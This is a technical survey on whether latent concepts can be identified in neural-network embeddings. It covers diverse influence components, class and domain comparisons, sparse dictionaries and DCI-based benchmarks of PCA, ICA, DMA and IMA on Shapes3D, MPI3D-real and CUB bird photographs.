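Nguyen and Fu's method, Diverse Influence Component Analysis, requires the observed variables to respond to the components in sufficiently different ways. Every component may affect every observed variable, so the effects need not be disjoint. They need not be orthogonal either, and the components can be dependent.

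Each observed variable corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its sensitivities to the components. With two components, the condition requires these points to fit inside a diamond centred on the origin, with its corners on the axes. The smallest convex shape around the points must contain the largest ellipse that fits inside the diamond, and its boundary may touch the ellipse only where the diamond does. In higher dimensions, the diamond and ellipse become a generalised diamond and an ellipsoid. The diamond and the pattern of points may change from one observation to the next.

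For example, suppose eight variables have sensitivities (±0.8, ±0.2) and (±0.2, ±0.8), with every combination of signs. Every variable responds to both components, yet the points meet the condition. Adding a copy of the variable with sensitivities (0.8, 0.2) makes the components' effects non-orthogonal but leaves the convex shape unchanged. The components are still recoverable, although the assumptions of both DMA and IMA fail.

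Under the learning criterion, an autoencoder must reconstruct the data exactly and maximise the average of log det(JᵀJ), where J is the decoder's Jacobian. The quantity log det(JᵀJ) is twice the logarithm of the volume of the box that the effects span. Increasing the size of the effects could make this volume grow without limit, so the criterion also restricts the sum of the absolute sensitivities of each observed variable.

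In the example, these sums are all 1. If a model rotates the two components by 45 degrees, the sums rise to 1.13. To stay within the limit, the model must shrink all the effects by that factor, which reduces the volume to 78 per cent of the correct solution's. Nguyen and Fu prove that if the condition holds everywhere, every optimal solution recovers each component up to order and an invertible function. They also prove an approximate version for cases where the condition holds only on a dense enough finite set of points.

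The condition requires at least twice as many observed variables as components, and each component must dominate at least one variable that it increases and at least one that it decreases. Nguyen and Fu argue that the condition is more likely to hold as the number of variables grows. But in photographs, more pixels will not help with a component such as darkness, which lowers every pixel's value. The condition also depends on units. Recording one variable in units one-tenth the size moves its point far from the origin, and the other points may then no longer fill the larger diamond.

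Nguyen and Fu tested the method on nonlinear mixtures of dependent components, built to satisfy the condition approximately. With five components and 60 observed variables, the average R² between the recovered and true components was 0.89, where 1 is perfect. An autoencoder with the IMA contrast reached 0.63, and an autoencoder that favoured sparse effects reached 0.67. In another test with three components, their method's score fell from 0.90 with 40 observed variables to 0.64 with five, below the required minimum of six.

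Nguyen and Fu also ran a more demanding test on a simulator of gene activity in cells, in which five regulatory proteins controlled 178 genes. They did not design the relationships between proteins and genes to meet their condition. Each recovered score predicted one protein's activity almost perfectly and the others hardly at all, while the sparse method separated two of the proteins only mildly. Regulatory proteins activate some genes and repress others, so the condition is more plausible here than for lighting in photographs. Calculating the determinant for every observation takes a lot of computation, which Nguyen and Fu name as a main limitation.

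### Comparing classes

Labels for whole images can also help, even when the concepts themselves are unlabelled. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) uses class labels and a hidden table that records which concepts depend on which classes. In its example, the class "shark" has the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", while "turtle" has "ocean" and "shell".

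One of their theorems compares two classes at a time and guarantees that the concepts found only in one class are separated from all the concepts of the other. Comparing sharks with turtles therefore separates "predator" and "sleek body" from "ocean" and "shell", but not necessarily "predator" from "sleek body".

Zheng and colleagues require *structural diversity* to recover each class-dependent concept individually. For every such concept, there must be a group of classes in which only one class has the concept and the remaining classes together have all the other class-dependent concepts. Adding a sleek fish that eats plankton to the shark and turtle would satisfy this for "predator", because only the shark is a predator, and the turtle and the fish together have "ocean", "shell" and "sleek body". If every class-dependent concept meets the condition, each one is recoverable up to order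 and an invertible function. Concepts unrelated to the classes, such as lighting, are recoverable only as a group unless further conditions hold.

The theorem allows the mixing process to be any smooth invertible function. It does not require a fixed number of classes, whereas a common earlier approach needs 2n + 1 classes for n concepts. But the relationship between classes and concepts must vary enough across the data, and the learning method must favour a table with few connections.

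The method allows concepts to depend on each other only through the class, so they must be independent within each class. Zheng and colleagues argue that "wings" and "feathers" are related in general but independent once we know that the animal is a bird. Such independence is less plausible for wing and head colour in a species whose males are brighter than its females, because the two colours still vary together within the species. Structural diversity can also fail when classes share most of their concepts. Their example is dog breeds that differ only in overlapping features such as "barks" and "furry".

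Their method recovered the concepts more accurately on synthetic data that met the structural conditions than on data that didn't. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, it found directions that changed a pullover's sleeve length, torso length and shoulder width. They named these directions by looking at generated images, so the result shows that the directions are interpretable but not that each matches one true component. In photographs of faces, some concepts remained entangled.

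### Comparing domains

*Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (Xu, Parkkonen and colleagues, 2026) uses data from several domains, such as different hospitals or people. The method requires knowing which domain each observation comes from, but it doesn't require concept labels or matching observations across domains. Its linear mixing is the same as an encoder storing concepts linearly, so the method could run directly on embeddings.

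They assume that the domains differ only in how strongly each component varies. In domain t, the embedding is e = DRₜz, where D is the same in every domain and Rₜ is a diagonal matrix of scaling factors. If G is the covariance matrix of the components, the embeddings in that domain have the covariance matrix

Cₜ = DRₜGRₜDᵀ.

G can contain any correlations, as long as no component is a linear combination of the others. The algorithm searches for the D, G and scaling factors that best reproduce the covariance matrices of all the domains. It does not use the shapes of the distributions, so it also works for Gaussian components.

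Extra domains help because the true components keep the same correlation across domains, while mixtures of them do not. In the earlier example, height and weight have a correlation of 0.8. Suppose that weight varies half as much in another population but its correlation with height is still 0.8. The sum and difference that PCA returned for the first population then have a correlation of 0.78 in the second, instead of zero.

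Xu and colleagues prove that (n + 3 choose 4) sufficiently varied domains are enough to recover n components, or 70 domains for 5 components and 715 for 10. Besides the usual ambiguities of order and scale, the signs of the recovered components can differ between domains. This sign ambiguity disappears if all the scaling factors within each domain have the same sign.

The number of domains the theorem requires is a worst-case figure. Counting equations and unknowns gives a lower limit of three domains for any number of components. In simulations, Xu and colleagues needed far fewer domains than the theorem requires. With 10 dependent components and only 10 domains, the average correlation between recovered and true components was 0.998, compared with 0.782 for FastICA. When the components were independent, FastICA did slightly better, with 1.000 against 0.994 in a test with 20 domains.

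Xu and colleagues also applied the method to brain scans of 565 people at rest, treating each person as a domain. It found five components, some with correlations as high as 0.96, while most of the comparison methods returned almost uncorrelated ones. The true components are unknown, and one of the five did not match any known brain network. The components were fairly stable when the analysis was repeated on resampled data, with an average correlation of 0.88 with the originals.

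The assumption of constant correlations is the main difficulty for concept discovery, because spurious correlations often differ between sources of data. For example, one photo collection might show pumpkins mostly at night and another mostly on farms by day. The correlation between "pumpkin" and "darkness" would then differ between the collections, and the model would no longer hold. In simulations, performance declined gradually as correlations differed more between domains, so small differences may be tolerable.

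### Sparsity

Sparse autoencoders rely on the assumption that only a few concepts are active in any one input, which makes it possible to recover more concepts than the embedding has dimensions. The theory comes from the classical field of *dictionary learning*.

Suppose each embedding is a linear combination of directions from a dictionary, with at most s directions active at once. The *spark* of the dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of directions. Squires and Ravikumar use their intersection theorem to derive a classical guarantee that the concepts are identifiable up to order and scale if the spark is greater than 2s.

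For example, the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) represent three concepts in two dimensions. Any two are linearly independent, but the three together are dependent, so the spark is 3. If only one concept is active at a time, the embeddings fall on three lines, and each line gives the direction of one concept. If two can be active at once, the embedding (1, 1) could come from the third concept alone or from the first two together.

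The proof first shows that each embedding has only one sparse explanation. Two combinations of at most s directions differ by a combination of at most 2s directions. If the spark is greater than 2s, this difference is zero only when the two combinations are identical. The proof then shows that a permitted re-mixing must map single axes onto single axes. The re-mixing must turn every sparse set of concepts into another sparse set, so it maps each subspace spanned by s concepts onto another such subspace. The subspaces that contain a particular concept intersect only along that concept's axis, so its image is also a single axis.

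Every combination of up to s concepts must be possible, though the concepts can be dependent. Strong dependence can violate this condition. Suppose every pumpkin photograph is dark, with pumpkin and darkness both active at strength 1. A dictionary with the directions "darkness" and "pumpkin plus darkness" then reconstructs the embeddings perfectly. It uses one active direction for each pumpkin photograph instead of two, so a method that rewards sparsity will favor the blended concept.

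Training an ordinary sparse autoencoder does not ensure that the guarantee holds, even when all the combinations occur. The training does not enforce a minimum spark, and many sparse autoencoders use a penalty that encourages sparsity without strictly limiting s. Squires and Ravikumar suggest checking the spark after training. If it is large enough, the learned dictionary is unique among dictionaries that also have a large enough spark, but one with a smaller spark might fit the data equally well.

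The check is difficult because calculating the spark is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large dictionary. A lower bound is faster to compute. If all directions have length 1 and the largest absolute cosine between any two is μ, the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ. With a largest cosine of 0.5, the bound gives a spark of at least 3, which guarantees recovery for only one active concept. Any 16,000 directions in 2,000 dimensions have a largest absolute cosine of at least about 0.02, so the bound can guarantee recovery for at most 24 active concepts.

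The actual spark may be much higher. Directions chosen at random almost always have the maximum spark of p + 1, so a trained dictionary may well pass an exact test. But the theorem assumes perfect reconstruction and unlimited data. With real data, directions that are nearly linearly dependent can give two sparse explanations that fit almost equally well, even if the spark is large.

### Comparison of the assumptions

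The table compares these approaches with PCA, ICA, DMA and IMA. None of them can determine the order of the components. "Any" distribution means the components may be dependent, although some theorems also restrict the range of their values.

| Route | Distribution of the components | Mixing | Side information | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Uncorrelated, with different variances | Linear and orthonormal | None | Each component, up to sign |
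| ICA | Independent, at most one Gaussian | Linear | None | Each component, up to scale |
| DMA | Any | Disjoint effects, linear storage | Encoder gradients | Each component, up to scale |
| IMA | Any | Orthogonal effects with unevenly changing strengths, linear storage | Encoder gradients | Each component, up to scale |
| One object per pixel | Any | Compositional and irreducible | Number and size of slots | Each object's block, up to an invertible function |
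| Additive decoder | Any | Sum of sufficiently nonlinear images | Division into blocks | Each block, up to an invertible function |
| Diverse influences | Any | Sufficiently diverse effects on at least 2n variables for n components | None | Each component, up to an invertible function |
| Class comparison | Independent within each class | Any smooth invertible function | Class labels | Each class-dependent component, up to an invertible function |
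| Domain comparison | Any, with the same correlations in every domain | Linear | Domain labels | Each component, up to scale and possibly a different sign in each domain |
| Sparse dictionary | At most s active, in every possible combination | Linear, with a spark above 2s | None | Each component, up to scale |

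## Controlled experiments with known concepts

Researchers know the value of every component in rendered images and laboratory photographs, so they can measure how closely discovered concepts match the truth. Leemann and colleagues compared PCA, ICA, DMA and IMA with a baseline of raw embedding coordinates on more than 300 embedding spaces, which took about 124 days of GPU time.

### The DCI score

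The main measure in these experiments is the DCI score, named after disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, give the formulas. Leemann and colleagues use the disentanglement part, D, which takes three steps to compute:

1. For each true component, train a predictor, such as an ensemble of decision trees, on all the concept scores. Record how much each score contributes to the prediction, and scale the contributions so that they add up to 1 for each component. Let R_ij be the contribution of score i to component j.
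2. For each score, calculate how its contributions divide among the K components: P_ij = R_ij / Σₖ R_ik.
3. Calculate D_i = 1 + Σⱼ P_ij log_K P_ij for each score, and average these values with weights Σₖ R_ik / K.

D_i is 1 if score i helps predict only one component and 0 if it contributes equally to all of them. With six components, D_i is 0.82 for a score that divides its contributions 90 to 10 between two components, and 0.61 for one that divides them equally between two.

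Suppose four scores are pure and the other two both mix floor colour and wall colour equally. The average is then 0.87, so completely mixing one pair lowers it by only 0.13. If we calculate D for just those two components and their scores, it drops to 0.

Eastwood and colleagues connect D to identifiability. They prove that the scores equal the components up to order and sign if D, completeness and informativeness are all 1, given a linear predictor, equal numbers of scores and components, and a common scale. A D of 1 alone guarantees less, because completeness falls when one component is spread over several scores, and informativeness falls when the predictions contain errors. A linear mixture that spreads every component evenly over all the coordinates has a D of 0, even though a linear predictor can recover the components from it perfectly.

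Leemann and colleagues trained the encoders and ran the discovery methods on correlated images, but they calculated the scores on the full dataset, where every combination of components is equally common. In a correlated test set, a score that measures only floor colour would also help predict wall colour, and the predictor might use it for both.

They report three other scores. The mutual information gap (MIG) compares how informative the best and second-best concept scores are about each component. SAP makes a similar comparison with prediction errors. For the FactorVAE score, they hold one component fixed, find the concept score that varies least, and check whether a majority vote can identify the fixed component from it.

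The best model can depend on which of these scores is used. In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025), DIP-VAE-II had the highest DCI (0.867) and FactorVAE (0.996) scores, while β-VAE had the highest MIG (0.169) and SAP (0.224) scores.

### Constructed images

The simplest experiments use images from generators that Leemann and colleagues wrote themselves. In FourBars, the four components affect separate pixels. ColorBar contains a single bar that varies in colour, width and vertical position. The effects of these three components overlap but are orthogonal, and their strengths change unevenly between images. Both generators are differentiable, so Leemann and colleagues could construct exact faithful encoders, which they then distorted with a random matrix D.

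The closed-form solutions behaved as the theorems predict. On FourBars, DMA recovered the components with a DCI score of 1, but IMA failed because the equally strong effects violate NEMR. On ColorBar, only IMA succeeded. Gradient descent gave the same pattern, although IMA converged more slowly. Even with perfect gradients, each method failed when the data violated its condition.

To compare DMA and IMA under noise, Leemann and colleagues varied the strengths of the effects in FourBars so that both methods could solve it. They added noise to the exact gradients and ran 500 optimisation steps with the determinant loss. Both methods scored above 0.9 without noise, and DMA stayed slightly ahead as the noise increased. The number of steps was fixed, so IMA's slower convergence could explain part of the difference.

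In *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning*, Sliwa and colleagues examined what happens when effects are not exactly orthogonal. They mixed independent sources with random neural networks of 2 to 20 layers, and the effects became less orthogonal with each added layer. For each mixing, they learned a false solution from Darmois's percentile construction. Up to about 10 to 12 layers, the false solution had a higher C_IMA contrast than the true mixing, so the contrast could still distinguish them.

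They then trained invertible networks to recover the sources, with and without a penalty on the contrast. They matched each recovered source to a true one and averaged the correlations between the pairs. With few layers, the penalty brought this average close to 1 in most runs. Beyond about 10 layers, results with and without the penalty overlapped, though they were still higher on average with it. Standard penalties on the size of the network's weights did not help in the same way.

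These results suggest that orthogonality is useful even when it is only approximate. But the random networks had orthogonal weight matrices, and the true and false solutions were harder to separate with a different choice of weights. The sources were also independent, an advantage for recovery that dependent concepts don't provide.

### Disentanglement training on correlated images

In *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data*, Träuble and colleagues tested whether training alone can separate dependent components. They trained 4,260 models, mostly variational autoencoders with added terms that encourage independent coordinates. For each dataset and correlation strength, they trained 180 models, combining six methods with six settings and five random seeds.

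They correlated one pair of components, c₁ and c₂, by sampling images with probability proportional to

exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)²/2σ²),

where α puts the two components on the same scale. A smaller σ, measured relative to the range of the components, gives a stronger correlation. For two components with ten evenly spaced values each, σ = 0.7 gives a correlation of about 0.2, σ = 0.4 about 0.45 and σ = 0.2 about 0.8.

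To measure entanglement, they linked every coordinate to the components it helps to predict, then removed the links from weakest to strongest. The score for a pair of components is the highest link strength at which the two remain connected through the coordinates. For object size and orientation in Shapes3D, the average score rose from 0.08 without correlation to 0.13, 0.26 and 0.38 as the correlation increased. The median for the other pairs stayed at about 0.09. The effect was smaller on dSprites, where the correlated pair's score rose from 0.11 to 0.17, and on MPI3D, a dataset of robot-arm images, where it rose from 0.16 to 0.20.

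In the strongly correlated Shapes3D models, one coordinate typically followed the direction in which size and orientation change together, and another the perpendicular direction. PCA made a similar error when it replaced height and weight with their sum and difference.

Träuble and colleagues explain why training favours this result. These models assume that their coordinates are independent. A model with separate coordinates for size and orientation would therefore generate all combinations of the two, including those rare in the data, and would fit the data less well. They prove that a model that assumes independence can reach the best possible fit to correlated data only if its coordinates are entangled.

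The standard scores, including DCI, showed no clear trend with correlation strength when calculated over all six components. This is understandable, since one mixed pair has little effect on the average. Of the scores calculated for the correlated pair alone, only DCI clearly tracked the entanglement.

The models still kept much of the information that a later method would need. One Shapes3D model could reconstruct unseen combinations of size and orientation, and the embeddings of these combinations extended the grid formed by the training images. A linear regression with only 100 labelled images reduced the entanglement between size and orientation from 0.38 to 0.17 at σ = 0.2, and from 0.26 to 0.10 at σ = 0.4. This suggests that the models had stored the two concepts largely as a linear mixture. DMA and IMA are designed to undo such mixtures without labels. Linear regression can fail for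 components without a natural order, such as colour, so the researchers also used a nonlinear correction for these.

Another solution was to train on pairs of images that differ in only one component. This often gave a perfect DCI score at every correlation strength, but it requires knowing which images form such pairs.

### Discovery in Shapes3D autoencoders

Leemann and colleagues trained four types of variational autoencoder and applied the discovery methods to their embeddings. Shapes3D contains 480,000 images, one for each combination of six components. According to *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024), the components are floor, wall and object colour (ten values each), size (eight), shape (four) and orientation (fifteen). Leemann and colleagues correlated one pair of components at a time using the formula above with a strength of 0.4, and trained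 five models for each case. The table gives the average DCI scores over all six components. "Background" refers to the wall.

| Autoencoder | Correlated pair | Raw coordinates | PCA | ICA | IMA | DMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE | Floor, background | 0.497 | 0.263 | 0.574 | 0.617 | 0.641 |
| BetaVAE | Orientation, background | 0.581 | 0.310 | 0.540 | 0.602 | 0.624 |
| BetaVAE | Orientation, size | 0.491 | 0.324 | 0.577 | 0.579 | 0.627 |
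| FactorVAE | Floor, background | 0.507 | 0.358 | 0.294 | 0.551 | 0.584 |
| FactorVAE | Orientation, background | 0.502 | 0.474 | 0.263 | 0.498 | 0.510 |
| FactorVAE | Orientation, size | 0.712 | 0.556 | 0.340 | 0.595 | 0.556 |
| BetaTCVAE | Floor, background | 0.619 | 0.400 | 0.540 | 0.623 | 0.666 |
| BetaTCVAE | Orientation, background | 0.613 | 0.421 | 0.497 | 0.652 | 0.664 |
| BetaTCVAE | Orientation, size | 0.659 | 0.450 | 0.627 | 0.638 | 0.748 |
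| DipVAE | Floor, background | 0.631 | 0.158 | 0.630 | 0.644 | 0.684 |
| DipVAE | Orientation, background | 0.652 | 0.160 | 0.651 | 0.624 | 0.679 |
| DipVAE | Orientation, size | 0.548 | 0.170 | 0.542 | 0.558 | 0.601 |
| Average | | 0.584 | 0.337 | 0.506 | 0.598 | 0.632 |

DMA scored best in 11 of the 12 cases. In the other case, the raw coordinates of FactorVAE scored 0.712, and every method lowered that score. Someone without labels could not have known to leave this embedding unchanged.

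Most of the gains are modest. The largest, for BetaVAE with floor and background, is 29 per cent, but the average is 0.048, or about 8 per cent. If we treat the standard errors as independent, DMA's lead over the raw coordinates exceeds two combined standard errors in only 5 of the 11 cases where it scores higher. For FactorVAE with orientation and background, the lead is 0.008, with standard errors of 0.05 and 0.08. The consistency of the gains across separately trained models is stronger evidence than any single gain.

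The averages also understate the improvement in the correlated components. Leemann and colleagues recalculated the DCI score using only the floor and background components. DMA raised it from 0.58 to 0.87 for BetaVAE and from 0.68 to 0.85 for FactorVAE. IMA did slightly better than DMA on the other two models, raising the score from 0.59 to 0.88 for BetaTCVAE and from 0.62 to 0.80 for DipVAE.

The size of DMA's lead depends on the measure. The next table gives the number of Shapes3D cases in which each method scored highest.

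| Measure | Raw coordinates | PCA | ICA | IMA | DMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCI | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| MIG | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| SAP | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| FactorVAE score | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

The results also depended on the strength of the correlation. At a strength of 0.2, with floor and background correlated, DMA beat the raw coordinates for three of the four autoencoders. For BetaVAE, which had the largest gain at a strength of 0.4, DMA scored 0.645 and the raw coordinates 0.666. Without correlation, no method was best for all four autoencoders. ICA was best for BetaTCVAE, with 0.642 against 0.598 for DMA, and practically tied with the raw coordinates for DipVAE, at 0.87. For FactorVAE, DMA reduced the score from 0.651 to 0.385, with a standard error of 0.17.

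### Gaussian components

Leemann and colleagues also sampled the Shapes3D components from a Gaussian distribution, where ICA is not guaranteed to work even without correlation. They gradually increased the correlation between floor and background colour. The raw BetaVAE coordinates worked under weak correlations, but their scores and those of ICA began to fall above about 0.5. DMA and IMA scored 0.145 higher on average than the raw coordinates up to a correlation of 0.85.

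The gain disappeared beyond 0.85. Leemann and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may have merged the two colours into one. If so, the embedding no longer contained enough information for any choice of directions to separate them.

They also added more correlated pairs, with correlations of about 0.7, until every component was correlated with another. The gain over BetaVAE remained roughly constant. They lowered the correlation for some combinations of pairs to keep the covariance matrix numerically stable, so the later steps change the strength of the correlations as well as their number.

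### A classifier with known components

To test the methods on a classifier, Leemann and colleagues divided Shapes3D into eight classes using four components with two values each: object colour, wall colour, shape and orientation. They also mislabelled some images near the boundaries between classes. They trained a small convolutional network with a six-dimensional embedding and searched the embedding for four concepts.

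| Method | s = 0.1 | s = 0.15 | s = 0.2 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw coordinates | 0.238 | 0.244 | 0.247 | 0.286 |
| PCA | 0.238 | 0.376 | 0.373 | 0.343 |
| ICA | 0.409 | 0.309 | 0.311 | 0.652 |
| IMA | 0.295 | 0.302 | 0.333 | 0.266 |
| DMA | 0.435 | 0.411 | 0.392 | 0.369 |

Here s sets the correlation strength, and smaller values again mean a stronger correlation. Without correlation, ICA was far ahead. At s = 0.2, its score had fallen by more than half, and DMA led 0.392 to 0.311. ICA recovered to 0.409 at s = 0.1. Leemann and colleagues attribute this recovery to two almost identical components behaving like one, which leaves three nearly independent components.

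DMA was the most stable method, but its advantage at s = 0.2 is small. PCA scored 0.373, which is within the standard errors of DMA's result. The scores are also low. DMA never reached 0.5, the DCI score it would get if every direction divided its contributions equally between two of the four components. The raw coordinates are a weak baseline in this test because Leemann and colleagues used only the first four of the six.

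### Photographs of a robot arm

MPI3D-real consists of photographs that show a robot arm moving an object and vary in seven known components. The arm and the object fill only a small part of each picture. Leemann and colleagues repeated the autoencoder experiment on these photographs and obtained much lower DCI scores. In the table, "joint 1" and "joint 2" are the arm's two directions of movement.

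| Autoencoder | Correlated pair | Raw coordinates | PCA | ICA | IMA | DMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE | Background, object colour | 0.340 | 0.116 | 0.237 | 0.355 | 0.334 |
| BetaVAE | Background, joint 1 | 0.277 | 0.174 | 0.205 | 0.349 | 0.317 |
| BetaVAE | Joint 1, joint 2 | 0.300 | 0.154 | 0.180 | 0.337 | 0.278 |
| FactorVAE | Background, object colour | 0.205 | 0.179 | 0.066 | 0.201 | 0.184 |
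| FactorVAE | Background, joint 1 | 0.239 | 0.234 | 0.090 | 0.226 | 0.218 |
| FactorVAE | Joint 1, joint 2 | 0.171 | 0.171 | 0.073 | 0.191 | 0.180 |
| BetaTCVAE | Background, object colour | 0.383 | 0.356 | 0.245 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| BetaTCVAE | Background, joint 1 | 0.359 | 0.328 | 0.260 | 0.316 | 0.325 |
| BetaTCVAE | Joint 1, joint 2 | 0.309 | 0.295 | 0.170 | 0.271 | 0.272 |
| DipVAE | Background, object colour | 0.235 | 0.090 | 0.234 | 0.230 | 0.249 |
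| DipVAE | Background, joint 1 | 0.181 | 0.088 | 0.180 | 0.182 | 0.188 |
| DipVAE | Joint 1, joint 2 | 0.232 | 0.091 | 0.232 | 0.230 | 0.253 |
| Average | | 0.269 | 0.190 | 0.181 | 0.268 | 0.260 |

The raw coordinates scored best in five cases, IMA in four and DMA in three. On average, neither DMA nor IMA improved on the raw coordinates. DMA did not score best by MIG in any of the 12 cases.

Leemann and colleagues attribute this to poor autoencoders, which reconstructed the background well but blurred the arm and the object. The embeddings may therefore not have contained the information that the methods were meant to recover. Training for 800,000 steps instead of 300,000 did not help. The researchers suspect that the images, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, were too small and that the network was too simple.

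Missing information would also lower the DCI score directly. The first step in computing the score scales each component's contributions to 1, even if the predictor cannot predict that component, in which case the contributions are mostly arbitrary.

Nonlinear storage may also be a problem. Eastwood and colleagues trained ordinary autoencoders on the same dataset and tested how well predictors could recover the components. With a seven-dimensional embedding, informativeness was 0.92, so most of the information was present. But their measure of how easily a simple predictor can extract it was only 0.71, compared with 0.90 for a 100-dimensional embedding. A small embedding can therefore contain the components without meeting DMA and IMA's requirement that they be stored linearly.

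Blurred reconstructions are a warning sign you can check for without labels. This check does not work for classifiers, because they do not reconstruct their input.

### Running time and the gap between DMA and IMA

In the Shapes3D experiments, DMA took about 1,140 seconds and IMA about 1,017, more than three times as long as PCA or ICA. Leemann and colleagues also ran DMA and IMA with 8,000 optimisation steps instead of 20,000, which made the running times roughly equal. DMA still scored best in 10 of 12 cases. It no longer scored best in the case where its gain had been largest with 20,000 steps. Its score there fell from 0.641 to 0.472, and the standard error rose to 0.14. Some of those runs had probably not converged.

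IMA's theorem covers a wider class of image generators than DMA's, as long as NEMR holds, yet IMA scored lower than DMA in 11 of the 12 Shapes3D cases. The average gap is 0.034 in the paper's table but 0.047 in its text. Shapes3D does not exactly meet either method's conditions, so the theorems do not predict which should win. Leemann and colleagues suspect that the DMA loss is easier to minimise, especially with noisy gradients, and the FourBars noise test supports this. IMA's lower scores therefore do not necessarily mean that the images fit its assumptions less well.

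DMA's advantage also depends on the data. On the robot photographs, each method beat the other in six cases, and IMA's average was slightly higher.

### What the imposed correlations leave out

These experiments involved six or seven components and used encoders with about five convolutional layers. Except in the classifier test, the researchers knew how many components the encoder needed to store. The results do not show how the methods perform when an encoder stores hundreds of components and their number is unknown.

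The correlations are also simple. Resampling only makes some combinations of concepts rarer, and at moderate correlation strengths the training data still include many exceptions. In ordinary photographs, two concepts may almost never occur apart, or their relationship may depend on a third concept.

Shapes3D also cannot show how strongly violating the assumptions affects the results. *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology* (2026) points out that object colour takes only ten values and size only eight, on a fixed grid, and that shading and coloured surroundings make the images hard to analyse mathematically. Researchers can compare neighbouring images, but they cannot calculate the exact effect of a very small change. Shape has four separate values with no small changes between them, so the Jacobian in the theorems is not defined for it.

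The same paper introduces FactoShapes, a generator of simple images with continuous components and an adjustable joint distribution. Such a dataset would let researchers vary the correlation between components and directly measure how much their effects overlap.

### Later benchmarks

*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) trains a model from scratch by requiring that recombined components still produce valid images. On Shapes3D, its average DCI score was 0.837 without correlation and between 0.798 and 0.806 when one, two or three pairs of components were strongly correlated. These scores are higher than DMA's, but the method builds a new representation, so it cannot explain an existing model.

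*SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides large synthetic datasets with known features for testing sparse autoencoders. When features were more strongly correlated, the autoencoders explained more of the variance in the data but detected individual features slightly less accurately. This fits earlier findings that sparse autoencoders combine correlated features into one. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

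In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated about 382,000 training sentences with four known concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and domain. They controlled the correlation between two concept values, such as positive sentiment and science, by repeating sentences that contained both. They then trained several types of sparse autoencoder on activations from the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and compared the autoencoders with linear classifiers trained on labels.

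The classifiers identified the concepts best at correlations up to 0.9, although their performance began to decline above 0.5. Autoencoders trained on the differences between pairs of sentences were unaffected by the correlation, as their theory predicts, but their training requires pairs in which concepts change.

All the sparse autoencoders had high disentanglement but low completeness. Most features responded to one concept, but each concept was spread over several features, and classifiers typically needed about ten features to reach their best performance at detecting a concept. Disentanglement, the only part of the DCI score that Leemann and colleagues use, would not have shown this spread.

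Mueller and colleagues also changed the strongest feature for each concept and found that the model's response often shifted on several other concepts too, despite high disentanglement scores. DCI measures how well a score predicts a component, so a high value does not guarantee that moving an embedding along the matching direction will change only that concept.

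## Tests on real photographs and language models

Nobody knows the true components of ordinary photographs or text, so researchers cannot calculate a DCI score or measure recovery in any other way. Instead, they can compare the discovered concepts with human labels for the data, or rerun the method and check whether it finds the same concepts.

Both checks can mislead. A concept that the network uses but the labels omit scores badly even when the method has found it exactly, and a blend of two attributes that usually occur together can score well on either attribute. If the concepts are identifiable, successful runs must agree, because only one solution meets the criterion. But runs can also agree because the method repeats the same mistake, as PCA does when it replaces height and weight with their sum and difference every time.

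### Concepts in bird photographs

Leemann, Rong and colleagues (2022) tried the label comparison on CUB-200-2011, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 312 annotated attributes, such as "primary colour: white". They trained a ResNet50 classifier on this dataset and searched its 512-dimensional embedding for 30 directions. The experiment appears in *Disentangling Embedding Spaces with Minimal Distributional Assumptions*, an early version of the paper on DMA and IMA.

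To score a concept, they averaged its values within each species and compared these averages with the species' values for each of the 312 attributes. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the species are in the same order on both. The concept's score was its highest correlation. They counted the two ends of a direction as separate concepts, because one end might show white birds and the other black ones. Thirty directions therefore give 60 concepts, and a result for "30 concepts" appears to be the average of the 30 highest scores among them.

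The final version of the paper adds two established discovery methods. ACE, which Ghorbani and colleagues introduced in 2019, cuts images into segments, passes each segment through the network and groups the segments with similar activations. Each group is a concept, and its direction comes from a linear classifier that separates the group from random images. ConceptSHAP, by Yeh and colleagues, trains a set of directions so that the concept scores alone are enough to reproduce the network's predictions. It then measures how much each concept contributes using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing credit. Neither method has an identifiability guarantee.

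| Method | Best concept | Best 10 | Best 20 | Best 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 0.659 | 0.618 | 0.585 | 0.559 |
| PCA | 0.789 | 0.602 | 0.497 | 0.440 |
| ICA | 0.515 | 0.442 | 0.412 | 0.390 |
| ACE | 0.623 | 0.579 | 0.550 | 0.527 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.655 | 0.596 | 0.568 | 0.545 |
| IMA, plain gradients | 0.657 | 0.601 | 0.564 | 0.535 |
| DMA, plain gradients | 0.701 | 0.626 | 0.585 | 0.559 |
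| DMA, integrated gradients | 0.710 | 0.657 | 0.615 | 0.587 |

The results for random directions and integrated gradients come from the earlier versions of the paper and do not appear in the final one. The scores for PCA, ICA, IMA and DMA with plain gradients are identical in the earlier and final versions, so the rows are comparable.

Among the methods other than random directions, DMA appears to be the best for 10 or more concepts, although PCA finds the best single concept. DMA leads ConceptSHAP by 0.014 at 30 concepts, which is small given that DMA's scores for 10 and 20 concepts had standard deviations of almost 0.03 across five runs. DMA with plain gradients does not beat random directions at 20 or 30 concepts. Every other method in the final version scores worse than random directions for 10 or more concepts.

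Leemann and colleagues write that their method outperformed PCA, ICA and the random directions. For 10 or more concepts, DMA did so with integrated gradients and with smoothed gradients, which scored 0.584 at 30 concepts. The researchers suggest that gradients in high-dimensional embeddings need some form of smoothing, although the identifiability theorem covers only plain gradients.

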